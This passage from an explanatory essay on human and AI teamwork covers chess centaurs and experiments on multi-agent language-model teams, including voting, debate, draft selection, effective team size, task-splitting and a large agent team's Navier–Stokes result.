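Some of the evidence is positive, since the customer-support agents kept part of their gains when the assistant stopped working. But employers who want people to catch the AI's mistakes may need to let junior staff do some work that the AI could do. Otherwise, junior staff may never learn enough to notice when it is wrong.

### When human help stops being useful

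Chess has had mixed teams of people and machines for longer than most fields. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary computers beat powerful chess machines playing alone, which is evidence of synergy. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers and comparing the suggestions. The machines calculated better than people, but people were still better at judging long-term plans and deciding which moves to examine closely.

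The machines then improved at these things too. The players kept their skills, but those skills no longer made up for anything the machines lacked. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that AI systems can now defeat the best human players. A player who overrules a modern chess program is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use such programs and have days to think, nearly all games end in draws, which leaves a person little opportunity to add anything.

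Other work may not follow the same course as chess, where the player and the program can both see the whole board and the rules define winning. A product developer may know something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer said last week, and colleagues may have to decide what they want before anyone can pursue it. King compares science to chess because both are abstract, but argues that people are still better at handling the physical world, using unwritten experimental knowledge and recognising which questions are important. These are reasons to expect human help to stay useful for longer in science than in chess, though AI may learn some of these skills too.

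Chess programs also played without human help, so players could tell when their help stopped being useful. An employer who never tests the AI alone could keep paying people to correct it long after their corrections started making the work worse.

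## Experiments with teams of AI models

Teams of AI models allow a cleaner test of the argument for diversity than teams of people. A human team is never perfectly homogeneous, but an experimenter can run sixteen exact copies of one model, then replace some of them with other models while keeping the questions, the instructions and the number of answers the same. A model also starts each run with no memory of the last one, so unlike a person, it can answer the same question alone, with copies of itself and with other models without remembering the question.

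Identical copies of a model can give different answers because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Experiments therefore need to test whether using different models adds anything beyond this chance variation.

These experiments mostly use four set-ups:

- In voting, each agent (a running copy of a model with its own instructions) answers separately, and the most common answer wins.
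- In debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, usually before a vote.
- In drafting, each agent writes a full answer, and then another model merges the drafts or a judge chooses one.
- In task-splitting, agents do different parts of the work.

### Two different agents against sixteen copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions in mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. The study used three small models from different companies: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some agents also had a persona, meaning an instruction to act as someone such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

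| Team | Highest accuracy with voting | Highest accuracy with debate | Agents needed to match 16 copies (voting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| Copies with different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Different models | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona were right 67.7% of the time when they voted, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. With debate, the figures were 67.9% and 65.5%.

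The vote probably didn't cause the pair's advantage. If a coin toss settles disagreements, a pair's expected accuracy equals the average of its two members' accuracies. The advantage must then come from something else, such as which two models were in the pair or instructions that made each of them more accurate.

The larger mixed teams are better evidence, because voting can correct mistakes when there are more voters. But the figure for copies is an average over three teams, one for each model, so a mixed team could beat it and still lose to copies of the best model. The experiment therefore shows that mixing models is better than using copies of one of the three picked at random, but it doesn't show synergy.

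### A law for effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent answers a team is worth. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling together each pull less hard than they do alone. Their formula is

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where ρ = c × N^(−β).

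N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how much their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. The parameter c sets the strength of this agreement, and β sets how fast it weakens as the team grows.

If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c, for the same reason that correlated errors limit the accuracy of an average of several guesses. If c is 0.5, for example, thirty agents are equivalent to only 1.94 independent ones. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

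Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated a team's effective size from the spread of its answers. A unanimous team counts as 1, and a team split evenly between two answers counts as 2. They ran debates within teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and within mixed teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. The questions came from MMLU-Hard (four-choice exam questions), GSM-Hard (word problems with a numerical answer) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

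In every case β was close to 0, so adding agents soon stopped helping. The ceilings in the table are estimates, which is why one observed value is slightly higher than its ceiling.

| | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, copies | 1.18 | 1.74 | 1.24 |
| Ceiling, mixed team | 1.86 | 2.85 | 1.80 |
| Effective size of 30 copies | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Effective size of 30 mixed agents | 1.34 | 2.25 | 1.27 |
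| Accuracy of 30 copies | 57.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy of 30 mixed agents | 44.5% | 32.0% | 30.3% |

Mixing models raised the ceiling on all three benchmarks but didn't remove it, although the paper's abstract says mixed teams escape it. The mixed teams also stayed well below their estimated ceilings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to small teams and used it to predict larger ones, the average error was 5.5% for teams of Qwen copies and 27% for mixed teams.

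A larger effective size didn't reliably make teams more accurate. The mixed team did better than the copies only on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard it did much worse, possibly because Llama and Ministral were weaker than Qwen on those questions. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of team may not have answered exactly the same questions.

Effective size also doesn't distinguish agents that make the same mistake from agents that all answer correctly. Working alone, Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions right. A debating team of five copies had an effective size of only 1.02, mostly because the copies were usually right and had little to disagree about.

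### What agents gain from debate

Debate seems to help largely because agents get a second chance to answer. On GSM-Hard, a single copy of Qwen was right 10% of the time. Thirty copies that debated were right 26.4% of the time, and thirty that only reread and revised their own answers were right 28.2% of the time. The difference between these two teams could be due to chance.

The agents that revised alone gave far more varied answers than those that debated, with an effective size of 6.1 compared with 1.8. In a third condition, agents saw other agents' answers to unrelated questions, and their effective size was 6.4. Much of this variety consisted of different wrong numbers, so it didn't make the team much more accurate.

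Debate can also lead a whole team to the same mistake. On GPQA, all 30 agents agreed on a wrong answer to 48% of the questions after debate, compared with 35% when they revised alone. Debate also required much more computation, because every agent had to read what the other 29 had written.

These results come mostly from copies of small models that had the same information. Agents that had read different documents would have more information to exchange, like people in a hidden-profile task, where each team member knows facts the others don't.

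### Different models and different roles

Giving copies of a model different personas is easier than finding different models, but it seems to change what the copies write more than which questions they get right. Yang and colleagues measured how varied the agents' explanations were on ARC, a set of school science questions. Their measure is 1 if all the explanations are the same and rises as the explanations become more varied.

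| Voting teams on ARC | Variety of explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Copies with different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving models personas made their explanations more varied than mixing different models did, but barely improved accuracy. A model playing a mathematician still has the knowledge it gained in training and will probably make many of the same mistakes. Models from different companies are trained on somewhat different data with different methods.

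However, personas did help teams that contained different models. Across all seven sets of questions, they raised the highest accuracy with voting from 71.5% to 76.9%. It isn't clear why they add about five points to a mixed team but only half a point to a team of copies, and this result needs replication.

Demographic personas are less related to the task. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave agents an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. They tested teams on questions about common sense, strategy and social situations, and on recognising implicit hate speech. In "flat" teams, the agents debated as equals and then voted.

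Personas lowered the accuracy of flat teams by 1.35 percentage points on average. The paper also reports the drop as Cohen's d, which is like Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. The effect was small overall (−0.21) but larger in individual settings (between −0.56 and −0.84). Personas improved flat teams' results on hate speech, perhaps because a persona is more relevant there.

This experiment compared teams with personas to teams without them, so it doesn't show that demographic diversity is harmful, even among AI agents. Personas could lower accuracy by distracting the model, whether or not they differ. Comparing agents with different personas to agents that all have the same one would help separate the two explanations. Among the teams with personas, the more diverse ones did slightly better on common-sense questions.

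### When a mixed team's best draft is worth having

Experiments on drafting at first seemed to contradict one another. In 2024 Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, in which several different models write drafts and another model merges them, and reported that it outperformed any single model. In response, Li and colleagues introduced Self-MoA in 2025, in which one strong model writes all the drafts, and reported that it usually outperformed Mixture-of-Agents.

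Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) argue in *When Agents Disagree* that a mixed team benefits only if it can identify its best draft. The team's drafts are often worse on average than those of its best model, but the best of them may be better than what that model typically writes.

They define a selector's quality, s, as how far it gets from the average draft to the best one. A selector that picks at random has an s of 0, and one that always picks the best draft has an s of 1. The expected quality of the chosen draft is then

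team's mean + s × (team's best draft − team's mean).

If copies of the best model all write equally good drafts, there is nothing to gain by choosing among them. The mixed team is better when

s > (best model's mean − team's mean) / (team's best draft − team's mean).

Suppose the best model averages 70, the mixed team's drafts average 64, and the best of those drafts averages 80. The threshold for s is (70 − 64)/(80 − 64) = 0.375. A selector with an s of 0.5 gets 72 from the mixed team, so mixing helps. A selector with an s of 0.25 gets 68, which is less than the best model scores alone.

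The threshold is higher if copies of the same model vary by chance, as they did on GSM-Hard. Suppose the best of their drafts averages 74. A good selector then also improves the homogeneous team, and the mixed team needs an s above 0.5 to beat it.

### Choosing, voting and merging

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this account on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction, ethics and summarising. In each condition, three agents wrote drafts, and a panel of AI judges compared the team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus alone.

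| Drafts written by | How the team settled on an answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose a draft | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| The same three models | The three agents voted on the drafts | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| The same three models | Claude Sonnet merged the drafts | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges chose a draft | 0.51 | 0.50 |
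| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku | Judges chose a draft | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Diversity helped only when judges chose among the drafts. But the judges who chose the winning draft also scored it, so the first column of win rates partly reflects their agreement with their own choices. When independent judges scored the answers, the differences between the main conditions shrank by 53% to 67% but kept the same direction. The independent figures come from two judges, because a third called nearly every comparison a tie.

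The experiment also doesn't establish synergy, because it compared the teams with Opus rather than with each team's best member. If another member writes better answers than Opus, judges could beat Opus just by always choosing that member's draft.

The merged answers may have lost because Claude Sonnet, a smaller and weaker model than Opus, wrote them. This is a simpler explanation than the loss of the best draft. Merging also took place only once, whereas Wang and colleagues used several rounds. Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that repeated merging works more like good selection, which could explain why the mixture succeeded in 2024.

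The team that included Claude Haiku, a much weaker model, had the highest win rate and cost less than half as much as the team with GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognise. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and because Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, removing GPT-5.4 may have mattered as much as adding Haiku.

### Shared mistakes and models that fit together

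Models from different companies aren't independent, because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

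Bertalanič and Fortuna measured agreement within their mixed teams after debate, counting right and wrong answers together. Agreement was 0.82 between agents built on the same model and 0.76 between agents built on different models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap was largest on GSM-Hard, with scores of 0.72 and 0.62 respectively. Using models from several companies therefore adds some variety, but less than one might expect from the number of companies.

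An alternative is to measure how well models complement each other. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven small models from different developers. They scored every possible team of three on its members' average accuracy, how rarely they got the same questions wrong, and how differently they spread their confidence across the answer options. They then tested the chosen teams on new questions from seven benchmarks.

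| Team | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best single model, asked three times | 71.9% |
| Three models chosen at random | 71.9% |
| The three most accurate models | 74.7% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and fit | 75.5% |

The last three rows combine the models using weights learned from earlier questions. These weights don't explain the whole advantage over the single model, since simply averaging the models' probabilities gave 74.8% for the three most accurate models and 75.5% for the team chosen for fit. The mixed teams did better than repeated answers from the best model, which is better evidence for mixing than a comparison with an average model.

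Choosing for fit added less than choosing for accuracy. Choosing for fit changed the team on only three of the seven benchmarks, where it raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average. On six further benchmarks, the overall gain was 0.3 points. The scoring formula also gave much less weight to the two measures of difference than to accuracy. Ability also mattered more than variety in the room-assignment experiment with people, though variety still helped.

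Teng and colleagues found that the most accurate models tended to be the most alike, and that some slightly weaker ones, such as GLM-4, differed more. A team can therefore gain by replacing one of its strongest members with a weaker one, if the replacement is right often enough when the others are wrong.

### Splitting a task among agents

Agents, even identical ones, can also save time by doing different parts of a task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on programming projects with twenty parts each. They used teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In some projects nearly all the parts were independent, while in others most had to be done in order.

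When the experimenters assigned the work in advance, the typical team worked 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Projects with independent parts gained the most, as Amdahl's law predicts. When agents had to divide the work themselves, the typical team was slower than one agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Self-organised teams also failed more tests while working, with a median of 19 compared with 4.

Agents failed when they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote another agent's finished work, or started on a part before the code it depended on existed. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun interfered with one another in similar ways until Sumner changed their instructions.

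Self-organised teams did have one advantage. Their agents spent less time waiting for the slowest member, because another agent could take over some of its work. With fixed assignments, one slow agent could hold up every agent whose part depended on it.

On projects whose parts had to be done in order, even teams with assigned work were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent, and they processed 5.83 times as much text. Organising a team may take more work than these figures show, because the experimenters divided the projects themselves. In practice, a person or another agent has to work out which parts depend on which.

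All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, so none had a comparative advantage at any part of the task. The experiment measures what a team gains from working in parallel but doesn't show whether specialists would gain more or have more trouble coordinating.

### What ten thousand agents can show

Coordination becomes harder as teams grow. Five agents form ten pairs that might need to communicate, while 10,000 agents form about 50 million. Very large teams therefore need some structure that limits which agents communicate with each other.

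Such teams can nonetheless succeed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's report that month, *"Why would you ruin your career?"* That is roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent.

Proving a theorem suits a large team unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' terms, the selector is perfect, so one correct proof among thousands of failures is enough. But if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces, all 10,000 copies will fail.

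The Navier–Stokes result shows that large numbers of agents can solve a very hard problem, but it does not show that the number of agents matters more than their variety. Agents built on the same model can still work on different parts of a problem or try different methods, much as Kitcher's chemists could. The agents also may not have supplied all the ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

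A single success also has no comparison group. To separate the effect of using many models from the effect of using different ones, researchers would have to give the same hard problems and the same computing budget to a team of copies of one model and a team of different but equally strong models, and count how many problems each team solved.
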